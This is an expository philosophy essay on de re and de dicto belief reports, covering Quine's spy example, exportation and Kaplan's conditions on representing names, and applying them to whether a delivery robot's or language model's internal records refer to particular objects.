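# De re and de dicto tests for whether machine representations refer to objects

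## What de re and de dicto attributions say

In the philosophy of language and mind, *de re* and *de dicto* attributions are two kinds of report about what someone believes, wants or otherwise represents. A de re attribution (Latin, "of the thing") relates a subject to a particular object and describes how the subject takes that object to be. A de dicto attribution ("of what is said") gives the content that the subject holds without relating the subject to a particular object. The American philosopher W. V. Quine started the modern discussion in 1956 with a story about a man who takes a stranger for a spy, and philosophers have since developed tests for deciding which kind of report a case supports. They meant these tests for people, but engineers now describe robots, language models and software agents in the same terms. The tests therefore also bear on whether a machine's internal states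 refer to particular objects or only hold contents that some object may happen to fit.

One sentence often allows both readings, and either can be true while the other is false. Aloni's *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic* gives the example "Ralph believes that the president of Russia is bald," where Putin is president but Ralph thinks Yeltsin is. On the de dicto reading, "the president of Russia" is part of how Ralph thinks, and the speaker reports a belief that Ralph would put in those words. On the de re reading, the phrase is the speaker's own way of picking out Putin, and the speaker claims that Ralph believes of that man that he is bald. Ralph could have formed this second belief from an uncaptioned photograph, without knowing that the man in it holds political office.

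Suppose the operator of a delivery robot in an apartment building says that the robot represents the parcel at door 3 as fragile. Read de dicto, this means that the robot has a representation with the content "the parcel at door 3 is fragile", which it could have even if there were no parcel at door 3. Read de re, it means that there is a particular parcel at door 3 and that the robot represents that parcel as fragile, though it might label the parcel "obstacle 17" and store nothing about doors.

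Belief is the usual example of a propositional attitude, and hope and doubt are others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines a propositional attitude as the mental state of having some attitude, stance or opinion about a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. A singular term is an expression that purports to pick out one thing. It can be a name ("Putin"), a demonstrative ("that box") or a definite description ("the parcel at door 3"). Two singular terms corefer when they pick out the same thing, whether or not anybody knows it. If the box at door 3 holds a vase that Mrs Okafor ordered, "the parcel at door 3" and "Mrs Okafor's parcel" corefer. In a de re report, a speaker can swap one for the other and the report stays true, because the term only has to direct the listener to the right object. In a de dicto report, the swap can make a true report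 false, because the robot may have no information about Mrs Okafor.

Logicians use scope, the stretch of a sentence that an expression governs, to write down the two readings. Bel φ means that the subject believes (or, more weakly, represents) that φ. The letter p stands for "the parcel at door 3", F stands for "is fragile", and ∃x means "there is something, x, such that".

De dicto: Bel ∃x (x = p ∧ F(x))

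De re: ∃x (x = p ∧ Bel F(x))

Aloni explains these formulas using possible worlds. Bel φ is true when φ holds in every world compatible with what the subject believes. The de dicto formula requires each of those worlds to contain a fragile parcel at door 3, but the parcel can differ between worlds. The de re formula requires the parcel that is actually at door 3 to be fragile in all of them. This simple treatment has problems when a subject meets the same individual twice without recognising him, so the formulas are more useful for stating what the two readings claim than for determining when the de re reading is true.

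### Report, state and relation

Someone checking the operator's claim could examine the wording of the report, the robot's internal state, or the relation between that state and the box. Philosophers have used "de re" in ways that conflate these. *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three senses of the term. In the syntactic sense, a pronoun or variable inside the attitude clause takes its value from a term outside it. In the semantic sense, coreferring terms can replace one another without changing the truth value. In the metaphysical sense, the attribution directly ascribes a property to the object itself. The first two senses concern sentences, while the third concerns the object's role in making the sentence true. Openshaw's *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* reserves "de re" for reports and uses "singular thought" for a thought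 that is about a particular object and does not depend on the object's merely fitting a description. This usage is clearer because a de re report can be acceptable even when the subject has no obvious singular thought.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, the hallmark of a de re attribution is that the speaker can describe the object however they like, whether or not the subject would accept the description. For example, a mother can truly tell her husband that their small son finds "the new Mexican teacher" too strict, even if the boy has no idea where the teacher comes from. It would be a mistake to infer from her sentence that the boy has the concept of being Mexican.

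In an example from Ernest Sosa, a commanding officer tells his captain that he wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow, without knowing who that is. The captain knows it is Smith and tells him, "The CO wants you to go first." Nobody would object to this report, yet the officer's wish doesn't seem to be about Smith in particular. Sosa takes such cases to show that there are no firm limits on de re reports. Saul Kripke compares such reports to a mother telling her child that a stuffed toy "is a duck", which is natural but not literally true. On either view, the captain's sentence is poor evidence of what the officer was thinking.

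A report can also fit a system that has no matching state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program whose many specific strategies lead it, in almost every game, to try to bring its queen out early. An onlooker will say that it wants its queen out, and this captures a real pattern in its play. But no programmer wrote an instruction to bring the queen out early, and the program stores nothing from which that instruction quickly follows.

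Suppose the investigator opens up the robot and finds a stored content in an object record, an internal state or set of states in which a system stores information as being about one thing. The record gives the object's location as door 3, its size as medium and its handling as fragile. She can read all of it and still not know which box it concerns. If the courier had left an identical-looking box of towels there instead, the robot would hold the same record, but "fragile" would be false of the box it had photographed. The philosopher Tyler Burge makes this point in *Other Bodies* with a man who believes of a sound apple that it is wholesome. If a rotten lookalike were in its place, his belief would be false, though everything inside him would be the same. Burge locates the difference in the man's relations to his surroundings.

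Contact with an object does not guarantee that a system has a state about it, either. Light from the box may reach the robot's camera and change thousands of pixel values, but the software may overwrite them a moment later without having separated the box from the wall behind it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a biological counterpart. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but later stages of the visual system have to reformat that information before it becomes explicit. Showing that the box affected the robot is therefore not enough to show that anything in the robot represents the box as fragile.

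### Descriptions that fit without contact

In the hardest cases, an object makes the content true, but the subject has never had anything to do with that object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two women, Sally and Brenda. Sally has purely general grounds for believing that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill. Brenda has been spying on Bill from her hotel room and has seen him enjoying himself. Both women believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, and Bill makes both beliefs true. It is natural to say that Brenda has a belief about Bill but strange to say that Sally does, because she could have reasoned the same way if someone else had been there instead. Some philosophers, including Sosa, accept that Sally's belief is also about Bill. They then need another way to explain the difference between the two women,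 which is hard to deny.

Two robots in the building could differ in the same way. One has driven past door 3, photographed the box and read the warning label. The other has not left its dock. Its scheduler contains the rules that every door gets one parcel on Tuesdays and that every Tuesday parcel contains glass, and from these it has derived the entry "parcel at door 3: fragile". The entry existed before anybody packed the box, and it would exist even if the courier had lost the box on the way. Both robots give the same answer when asked what is at door 3, and both slow down and grip gently when sent to fetch the parcel, so counting correct answers and undamaged deliveries would not distinguish them.

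This makes reference to particulars hard to establish. A definite description picks out whatever uniquely meets a condition. Openshaw gives the example of thinking about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was. Anyone can have this thought, and could have had it even if that cat had never existed. A thought experiment by P. F. Strawson raises a further difficulty. If the universe contained a distant region exactly like ours, general descriptions would fit something in each region, and without singular thoughts we couldn't think anything whose truth depended on our region alone.

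For software, the duplicate region could be as ordinary as a second building with the same floor plan, door numbers and delivery rules. The docked robot's entry would then fit a parcel in each building. The robot's operator will reply that the scheduler is installed in this building, which is a fair answer, but it relies on a connection between machine and place that is missing from the description.

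Interventions can reveal differences between the two robots that scores cannot. Suppose the investigator moves the box to door 4 in view of the robot that photographed it. If that robot tracks boxes, it will now apply "fragile" to the box at door 4. The docked robot will keep its entry at door 3 and apply it to whatever turns up there. This would be good evidence that one record follows a box and the other follows a slot in a schedule. It would not settle what kind of connection to the box is enough for a record to be about it, and philosophers disagree on that question.

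### Belief and weaker representation

Whether a delivery robot has any beliefs for the reports to describe depends on what belief requires. Representationalists hold that a believer must have an internal representation with the right content, and that the representation must play a belief-like role, for instance by being available for inference and planning. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true; recent versions add dispositions to draw conclusions and to have certain conscious experiences. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes good sense once an observer treats it as acting rationally on beliefs and desires.

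Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply these theories to language agents, programs that combine a language model with components for observing, remembering and planning. Their main example is a simulated town from 2023 in which each character keeps a "memory stream" of plain English sentences. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they survey allow that such agents have beliefs and desires. An exception is a theory that requires dispositions to conscious experience, on which the agents are borderline believers at best if they have no such experience.

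The case for attributing beliefs is weaker for a bare language model, which may answer the same question differently for different users. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers this objection but still treats the question as "largely an empirical" one, because internal states that play the role of belief would help a system solve problems. *Are language models rational?* (2024) is more guarded, because a model can carry the information that Paris is the capital of France without believing it, even if its states represent the world. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four sensible conditions for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. But a state could meet all four while its content stayed wholly descriptive, as Sally's does. Granting that a machine has beliefs therefore does not show that any of them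 is about a particular thing.

Denying that the robot has beliefs doesn't show that its representations fail to refer to objects, either. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, even though it may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense. He counts such states as "generalized propositional attitudes", partly to avoid having to settle whether AI systems have minds. The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly held that certain marine bacteria represent a direction but are too simple to have beliefs. The bacteria have internal magnets whose function is to indicate the way to oxygen-poor water. We can ask which room's temperature the thermostat represents, and sensibly answer that it is the room the thermostat hangs in, although the device has no term for any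 room. We can ask the same question about which box the robot's record represents, whether or not the robot has beliefs.

Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the next, the state must hold information that is relevant to the system's goals or hold it in a usable format. At the most demanding level, the system must actually use the state. Under the permissive notion, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture all at once, and no response counts as a mistake. A test of reference needs a stricter notion, because we can't say that the robot is wrong about a box unless we can say which box it is wrong about.

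Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include the capacity for error. Harding included it in an earlier proposal, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Both accounts require a state to carry information and to affect what the system does. So the investigator should check that the entry "fragile" changes how the robot handles a box before she asks which box the entry is about.

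## How Quine tests a belief report

An investigator can learn a good deal about the robot's parcel report before opening the robot, by working out what the report implies. Quine (1956) did this for reports about people in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. He asked when a sentence about someone's beliefs, wishes or efforts also commits the speaker to a particular thing that the belief, wish or effort is about.

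### Lions, sloops and spies

"Ernest is hunting lions" can mean that Ernest is after a particular lion, perhaps an escaped circus animal. More likely it means that any lion will do. Quine calls the first reading relational and the second notional. Someone who wants a sloop may want a particular boat or "mere relief from slooplessness". Romance languages can mark the difference with the mood of a verb. "Procuro un perro que habla", with an indicative verb, means that there is a talking dog and I am looking for it. With the subjunctive "hable", it means that I am looking for any dog that talks, and there may be none.

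To write this in logical notation, Quine rephrases hunting as striving to find.

Relational: ∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest strives that Ernest finds x)

Notional: Ernest strives that ∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest finds x)

The rephrasing turns hunting into a propositional attitude, so the same pattern covers belief. These are Quine's own numbers:

(7) ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

(8) Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

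Statement (7) means that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and (8) means that Ralph believes there are spies. Most of us believe that there are spies but suspect nobody in particular. A delivery robot whose log entry reads "searching for parcel" could likewise be looking for any parcel or for a particular one. It is looking for a parcel notionally if its instructions are to put some parcel in an empty locker, and relationally if they are to bring back the box it photographed this morning.

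### The man in the brown hat

In (7), the quantifier ∃x stands outside the belief clause and binds a variable inside it. Philosophers call this quantifying in, and Quine thinks it "a dubious business". He explains why with a story. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and takes him for a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this. Quine asks whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy.

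Quine uses a substitution test, which he stated most fully a few years later in *Word and Object* (1960). If a term in a true sentence only specifies an object, the sentence stays true when any other term for that object replaces it. He calls a position that passes this test purely referential. The name in "Tully was a Roman" passes, since Tully is Cicero and "Cicero was a Roman" is also true. The name in "'Tully was a Roman' is trochaic" fails, because the sentence is about the rhythm of the quoted words, which changes with the name.

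The test's result can depend on how we read the sentence. In another of Quine's examples, a commissioner is looking for the chairman of the hospital board, who, unknown to him, is now also the dean. Someone who agrees that the commissioner is looking for the chairman but denies that he is looking for the dean treats the position after "looking for" as not purely referential. Someone who concludes that he is looking for the dean, even while knowing that he has been avoiding the dean, treats the same position as purely referential. An investigator therefore has to decide how to read a report before applying the test to it.

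For Ralph, the test goes like this:

1. Ralph sincerely says, "The man in the brown hat is a spy." So he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. This is Quine's (12).
2. Ralph sincerely denies "The man seen at the beach is a spy." So he does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy. This is Quine's (13).
3. The man in the brown hat is the man seen at the beach.
4. If we could swap the descriptions in (12), we would get "Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy", which contradicts (13).

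Since (12) and (13) are both true, the swap has turned a truth into a falsehood, and "believes that" creates a referentially opaque context.

Steps 1 and 2 rely on principles that connect what people say with what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* calls them Disquotation and Converse Disquotation. Under Disquotation, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Under Converse Disquotation, someone who denies the sentence in the same way, or withholds acceptance, does not believe what it expresses.

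The converse principle is much easier to doubt. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, points out that Quine assumes something close to it without argument, and that without it the swap would succeed and there would be no problem to solve. Salmon (1995), in *Relational Belief*, does without the principle and holds that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy even if Ralph sincerely denies it. If a robot has no language, the investigator would need a substitute for denial. She might use the fact that the planner stacks heavy boxes on an object whenever it retrieves that object under a certain label.

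Quine concludes from the failed substitution that (7) is nonsense. In (7), x stands for a person, however anyone describes him, so there should be a fact about whether Ortcutt himself meets the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy". But he seems to meet it when we describe him as the man in the hat and to fail it when we describe him as the man at the beach. Quine therefore holds that the condition makes no sense as a condition on the man himself. McKinsey (1998), in *The Grammar of Belief*, uses "Quine's thesis" for the general claim that it is meaningless to quantify into an opaque context.

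Cohen (2008) explains in *Quine*, a set of teaching notes, why we can't solve the problem by reading (7) as requiring only that some phrase, put in place of x, makes the sentence true. That reading is too weak, because Ralph could satisfy it just by believing that the shortest spy is a spy, without having anyone in mind.

Salmon thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that quantifying in is meaningless, and he seems to be right. Writing in 1990, when George Bush was the American president, he uses the open sentence "In 1978, x was a Republican". It is true with "George Bush" in place of x and false with "the United States President", because a Democrat held the office in 1978. Yet it is plainly true of Bush himself. A defender of Quine could reply that dates work differently from beliefs, so Salmon also appeals to a theory that Bertrand Russell published in 1905. On that theory, "that x is a spy"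 can pick out a proposition with Ortcutt himself as a constituent, and Ralph either believes that proposition or doesn't. Many philosophers reject such propositions, but if the theory is even coherent, quantifying in is not meaningless. The Ortcutt case still shows that an investigator can't tell from a believer's response to one description of a man whether he believes something of that man.

If Quine had only banned (7), he would have had no way to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and he calls such relational statements "indispensable". A security officer would act on "There is someone whom I believe to be a spy" but ignore "I believe there are spies", and Crawford notes that in 1960 Quine wrote of the "urgent information" in the first, in contrast to the second.

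### Belief with two places and belief with three

Quine first considers giving "believes" two senses, one that forbids (7) and one that allows it. In the second sense, Ralph would believe both that the man at the beach is a spy and that he isn't. Quine drops this idea and instead keeps a single sense of belief but varies the number of things it relates.

Two-place belief relates a believer to a proposition:

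(14) Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy.

Three-place belief relates a believer, an attribute and an object, where an attribute is a property such as being a spy:

(15) Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt.

The expression "z(z is a spy)" names the attribute. Quine admits that the wording is barbarous, but it separates the opaque part of the report from the rest. Only the names of propositions and attributes are opaque. In (15), "Ortcutt" stands outside the attribute's name, so any other term for the man can replace it without changing whether the report is true. This means (15) can't be shorthand for a two-place belief in the proposition that Ortcutt has the attribute, because that would put his name inside an opaque clause.

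A second test now becomes available. Existential generalisation is the step from a statement about a given thing to the statement that there is something of which it holds. Statement (15) allows the step:

(17) ∃x (Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x)

This expresses what Quine wanted (7) to express, but the quantifier no longer binds a variable inside an opaque clause. We can't draw this inference from statement (14), because the name there is part of the name of a proposition.

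Belief can also have four or more places. Tom may believe of Cicero and Catiline that the one denounced the other. The extra places matter when the same object turns up twice, as in a case Salmon takes from the philosopher David Kaplan. Suppose Ralph thinks that the man in the brown hat is taller than the man at the beach. Both men are Ortcutt, so a three-place report would have Ralph believing of Ortcutt that he is taller than himself, which Ralph would have to be insane to think. Kaplan instead reports the relation "taller than" and lists Ortcutt twice. The same correction applies to a robot that has logged one box in two records with different estimated weights. The report should give the relation "heavier than" and list the box twice, because the robot does not represent anything as heavier than itself.

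### Carrying a term outside the clause

Exportation is the step from the two-place form to the three-place form, and in 1956 Quine thought that it held in general. Crawford's statement of the rule includes a premise that Quine left tacit, that the object exists:

S believes that a is F.

a exists.

So S believes z(z is F) of a.

Quine illustrates the rule with the step from (14) to (15). In the story, though, (14) is false, since Ralph would deny that Ortcutt is a spy. The support for (15) has to come from the man in the brown hat, and Cohen fills in the steps:

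(12) Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.

By exportation, Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of the man in the brown hat.

The man in the brown hat is Ortcutt.

(15) So Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt.

The swap in the last step is legitimate because exportation has already moved the description out of the opaque clause. Ralph's opinion of the man at the beach goes the same way:

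(20) Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy.

(21) By exportation, Ralph believes z(z is not a spy) of the man seen at the beach.

(22) That man is Ortcutt, so Ralph believes z(z is not a spy) of Ortcutt.

Statement (20) is easy to confuse with (13), but (20) attributes an opinion to Ralph, while (13) only denies that he has one, and exportation doesn't apply to the lack of an opinion. Ralph doesn't believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy, but he does believe it of that man, because he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and the two are the same man. Similarly, an investigator who finds no "fragile" flag on a record labelled "obstacle 17" can't conclude that the robot doesn't represent that box as fragile, because the robot may have flagged the same box in another record.

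Statements (15) and (22) are both true, so Ralph believes of one man that he is a spy and that he isn't. This doesn't yet make Ralph illogical. For that we would need something like

(23) Ralph believes z(z is a spy ∧ z is not a spy) of Ortcutt.

We could reach (23) only by combining two attributes that Ralph believes of the same object into a single attribute that he believes of it, which Quine thinks it undesirable to allow. The attribute in a three-place report describes how Ralph takes the man to be, and Ralph has never taken anyone to be both a spy and not a spy. He would first have to realise that he had seen one man, not two, and then he would presumably give up one of his opinions. It is also the case that (22) does not directly contradict (15). The contradictory of (15) is the false claim that Ralph does not believe z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt.

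Suppose the robot logged a box in the lobby as "obstacle 17, not fragile", and an hour later logged the same box at door 3 as fragile. The robot is now in Ralph's position. A program that checks each record for contradictions will find none, because the mistake is that nothing in the robot links the two records as descriptions of the same box.

The speaker chooses the term outside the "that" clause, so Tom can believe of Cicero that he denounced Catiline and still reject the sentence "Cicero denounced Catiline", as Cohen notes. He could believe this even if he had no name for Cicero. A wrong answer to a question that uses the investigator's name for an object is therefore weak evidence against a de re attribution.

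### A mouse's fear in English

Quine uses propositions and attributes reluctantly, calling them "creatures of darkness", because nobody has a clear rule for when two of them are the same. Sets have a clear rule but cannot replace attributes. The set of unicorns and the set of griffins are the same empty set, yet a person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. Quine therefore suggests using sentences. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" becomes "Ralph believes-true 'Ortcutt is a spy'", and the three-place form becomes "Ralph believes 'y is a spy' satisfied by Ortcutt".

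For Quine, the quoted sentence belongs to the person making the report, so the subject need not speak English. We may describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse's fearing true a certain English sentence. Quine calls this "unnatural without being therefore wrong", much like calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise, which is accurate even though there were no clocks at the time.

This helps with machines. The robot's record may be a row of numbers with a 2 in the handling field. An engineer can still report that the robot represents-true "the parcel at door 3 is fragile", provided the row has that content. Likewise, a researcher can use an English sentence to report a language model state made up of thousands of numbers.

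But the permission covers only the form of the report. A report of that form can still fit a system with no matching state, as with the chess program and its queen. Quine says that the line between those who believe something and those who "do not quite believe" it is vague and obscure. The form of the report also doesn't show how a state is built. The English sentence has a subject and a predicate, but the robot might not have separate components for the box and its fragility.

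Quine adds that a complete report must name the language of the quoted sentence, since the same string could mean different things in two languages. This matters when an investigator quotes the machine's own code, because a 2 in the handling field might mean "fragile" in one version of the software and "keep upright" in the next. Quine also concedes, following the logician Alonzo Church, that the version quoting a sentence isn't an exact synonym of the original report. A German who knows no English can understand "Er glaubt, dass es Einhörner gibt" (he believes that there are unicorns) but can't infer from it that the man believes what the English words "There are unicorns" mean. Quine therefore claims only that the two versions are true in the same cases.

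### Why two places need not mean notional

Many readers have taken the two-place and three-place forms to be Quine's notation for notional and relational belief. Crawford argues that this treats two distinctions as one. A state of mind is relational if it relates the subject to some particular thing, and notional if it doesn't. One test is to add "but no one in particular" to the report. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy, but no one in particular" makes sense. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" makes no sense with that addition, so it reports a relational state, even though it has the two-place form of (14). The number of places determines which terms a speaker can swap or generalise from, but it doesn't determine what kind of state the subject is in.

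This creates a difficulty for Quine, who holds that Ortcutt "does not receive reference" inside a two-place report. If so, how can exportation draw a conclusion about Ortcutt from a premise that isn't about him? Crawford considers this the real problem with the rule, and he adopts a solution from the philosopher Brian Loar:

Ralph believes z(z is the man in the brown hat ∧ z is a spy) of Ortcutt.

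The description inside the attribute records how Ralph is thinking of the man, so we can't replace it with another term for him. The name outside the attribute links the belief to Ortcutt. If we drop the part about the hat, we are left with (15), without having to move any term out of an opaque clause.

Loar's form also helps with an objection of Kaplan's. Suppose Ralph later becomes unsure whether the man at the beach is a spy. (15) is still true because of his belief about the man in the brown hat, so we can't report the change by saying that Ralph no longer has a view on whether Ortcutt is a spy. Crawford replies that Ralph has stopped believing of Ortcutt that he is the man at the beach and not a spy, without coming to believe that he is the man at the beach and a spy. His belief about the man in the brown hat hasn't changed. In the robot example, the handling field of one record is now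 blank, while the other record still contains "fragile".

In *Relational Belief Reports*, Recanati (2000) reaches a similar view about names. A report can be both relational and opaque, as when Ralph believes of Cicero, thought of as "Cicero", that he denounced Catiline. But Recanati and Crawford disagree about definite descriptions, such as "the parcel at door 3". For Recanati, a description inside the belief clause normally reports a general belief, which anything that fitted the description could make true. Crawford doubts that such a report can be notional. He says that a driver looking for the exit of an unfamiliar car park is looking for a particular exit, even though she doesn't know where it is. He would say the same of a bounty hunter hired to catch a circus's escaped lions, even though the hunter has never been within a hundred miles of them.

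By Crawford's standard, even the robot that never left its dock is in a relational state if there is exactly one parcel at door 3. Recanati holds the stricter view that a belief about a particular object must rest on perception, memory or communication. His usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes the docked robot from the robot that photographed the box.

### The parcel report in both forms

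The operator's claim about the robot can now take either form.

Two-place: The robot represents that the parcel at door 3 is fragile.

Three-place: The robot represents z(z is fragile) of the parcel at door 3.

Suppose, as before, that the parcel at door 3 is Mrs Okafor's. The two forms then support different conclusions.

| Inference | Two-place report | Three-place report |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "the parcel at door 3" with "Mrs Okafor's parcel" | Not valid | Valid |
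| Conclude that there is a parcel at door 3 | Not valid | Valid |
| Conclude that there is something the robot represents as fragile | Valid only with exportation and the premise that the parcel exists | Valid |
| Conclude that the robot represents something as being at door 3 | Valid if the robot draws simple consequences | Not valid |
| Combine with a report that the robot represents the same box as not fragile, and conclude that it represents the box as both | Not valid | Not valid |

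The person who makes the report can draw these inferences, but the robot may be unable to. If Mrs Okafor phones to say that her parcel is upside down, the operator can conclude from the three-place report that the robot represents her parcel as fragile, but not that the robot can match her message to its record.

The three-place form does not imply the two-place form, since the robot may have filed the box as "obstacle 17". Exportation is the inference from the two-place form to the three-place form, and the 1956 version of the rule is very permissive. The docked robot satisfies the two-place report through its scheduler's entry, and the parcel exists. By exportation, there is a particular box that this robot represents as fragile, just as there is for the robot that photographed it. Quine later rejected the general rule, as Recanati recounts, after other philosophers applied it to a man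 who merely believes that the shortest spy is a spy.

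## When exportation fails and how it has been restricted

Suppose that Ralph suspects nobody in particular. Like most of us, he believes that there are spies, and he also believes that no two of them are the same height. Kaplan, in *Quantifying In* (1968), shows how Quine's rule turns these harmless opinions into a suspicion of somebody:

1. Ralph believes that there are spies.
2. He believes that spies all differ in height, so he concludes that one of them is the shortest. He therefore believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
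3. There is in fact exactly one shortest spy.
4. By exportation, Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of the shortest spy.
5. By existential generalisation, there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Line 1 is Quine's statement (8) and line 5 is his statement (7), which the three-place form was meant to distinguish. Kaplan remarks that the FBI would not care about Ralph's belief that no two spies are the same size.

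The argument doesn't depend on an odd belief about heights. Everybody knows that two people can't be born at exactly the same time in exactly the same place, so Kaplan orders spies by time of birth, breaks ties by the distance of the birthplace from a few fixed points, and calls the first "the least spy". Although "the shortest spy is a spy" is close to trivial, the argument also works with a belief that isn't. If Ralph believes that all members of the American Communist Party are spies, but knows none of them, he can believe that its shortest member is a spy.

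The same derivation works for the delivery robot that never left its dock. Suppose its scheduler contains only the entries "some of today's parcels are fragile" and "no two parcels weigh the same", from which it derives "the lightest fragile parcel is fragile". If such a parcel exists, exportation lets the operator infer that there is a particular parcel that the robot represents as fragile. But nobody could tell from the robot's entries which parcel to wrap.

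Tayebi (2019), in *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation*, reports that R. C. Sleigh published cases of this kind in 1967 and 1968. Burdick (1991), in *A notorious affair called exportation*, credits Jaakko Hintikka with the argument that changed Quine's mind, and adds that Sleigh also urged it. The argument convinced Quine that he could not hold both that exportation is always admissible and that (7) differs significantly from (8), so he gave up the rule. Kaplan and Hintikka tried to save part of it by limiting the terms that a speaker may export.

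### Kaplan's three conditions

Kaplan wanted to define three-place belief using two-place belief and a relation between names and things. He counts any singular term as a name, including a description. His first attempt uses denotation, where a name denotes whatever it fits:

∃α [α denotes Ortcutt ∧ Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

This means that some name denotes Ortcutt and that Ralph believes the sentence we get by putting that name in place of α. The definition makes exportation valid, since "the shortest spy" denotes the shortest spy if there is one. But what a name denotes doesn't depend on Ralph. English speakers all have roughly the same stock of names, so under this definition they could all have de re beliefs about the same people.

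Kaplan therefore replaces denotation with a relation that he calls representing, written R. The relation R(α, x, Ralph) holds exactly when the name α and the person x meet three conditions:

(i) The name denotes the person.

(ii) In Ralph's use, it is a name *of* that person.

(iii) It is sufficiently vivid.

The final version of "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" is then:

∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

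The italicised "of" concerns how Ralph came to have the name. Kaplan explains it by comparing names with pictures. A portrait of one twin may resemble both, but it is a picture only of the twin who sat for it. A police artist's drawing based on witnesses' descriptions is a picture of the criminal, even if it looks nothing like him. If the artist draws Santa Claus from a poem, the drawing is a picture of nobody, even if people dress up to look like it. Likewise, a name is of a person for Ralph only if that person played a significant part in the causal chain that gave Ralph the name.

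Vividness depends only on Ralph's present state of mind. A vivid name combines the images, names and partial descriptions that Ralph uses to bring someone to mind, and that person has a major role in what Kaplan calls Ralph's "inner story". Ralph need not be able to find the person or to recognise him on every occasion, since parents and police often can't find people they know well. Nor need Ralph have met him, since a scholar may be better acquainted with Julius Caesar than with his own neighbour.

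To see what each condition contributes, we can look at names that meet only the other two.

Suppose Ralph has watched a man for years and knows a great deal about him, but is wrong about where he was born. A name made from everything Ralph believes about the man would be vivid and come from the right man, but it would denote no one, because nobody fits the whole description. Kaplan thinks nearly all our most vivid names are like this. His remedy is to cut out the errors and look for the largest core that comes from and denotes the same person. If that core is still vivid, it represents that person. A name may contain two cores if Ralph has merged two people, for instance because somebody introduced Wyman to him as Ortcutt. We can then say that Ralph believes two men to be one, which we could not say if we just looked for whoever fitted the whole name best.

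In *The Objective Dimension of Believing De Re*, Kvart (1992) describes a case in which an observer's description is vivid and denotes someone, but his belief lacks the right cause. A man looks out of a railway station window on a foggy day and thinks he sees somebody in some detail twenty feet away. He is actually looking at a shape in the fog, which is too thick to see through beyond five feet. By coincidence, a man who looks just as the observer imagines is standing twenty feet away. "The man in front of the station" denotes this man, but he had no part in producing the observer's belief. A second observer at the next window, where the fog is thinner, could have exactly the same mental picture, but caused by the man. Kvart concludes that only the second observer has a belief about the man.

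Kaplan illustrates a name that lacks only vividness with Sherlock Holmes, who has just examined a body. "The murderer" denotes the murderer, and it is a name of him for Holmes because the murderer left the evidence that Holmes is looking at. Without the vividness condition, it would already be true to report that there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer. Kaplan objects that such a report should "presage an arrest and not the mere certification of homicide". As Holmes gathers evidence, his description may become vivid enough for the report to be true.

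"The shortest spy" fails the causal condition because no particular spy caused Ralph to have the description. The description isn't vivid either, so the vividness condition could block the derivation by itself. But Kaplan would still need the causal condition to ensure that a vivid name is exported to the right person.

The formula requires only one representing name for which Ralph believes the sentence. University of Washington's *Kaplan*, a lecture handout, points out that "the man seen at the beach" also represents Ortcutt, although Ralph does not believe the sentence containing that description. So "Ralph does not believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy" has two readings:

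∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ ¬ Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

¬∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

In the story, the first reading is true and the second is false. If a robot has two records of one box, the first reading requires only that one record lack the "fragile" flag, while the second requires that both lack it. Quine's three-place notation does not mention the name, so it can't express the first reading.

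### Knowing who someone is

Under Hintikka's restriction, a speaker may export a name from a report of someone's knowledge if the subject knows who the named person is. For a report of belief, the subject need only have an opinion about who that person is. Ralph has no opinion about who the shortest spy is, so the derivation stops at line 4.

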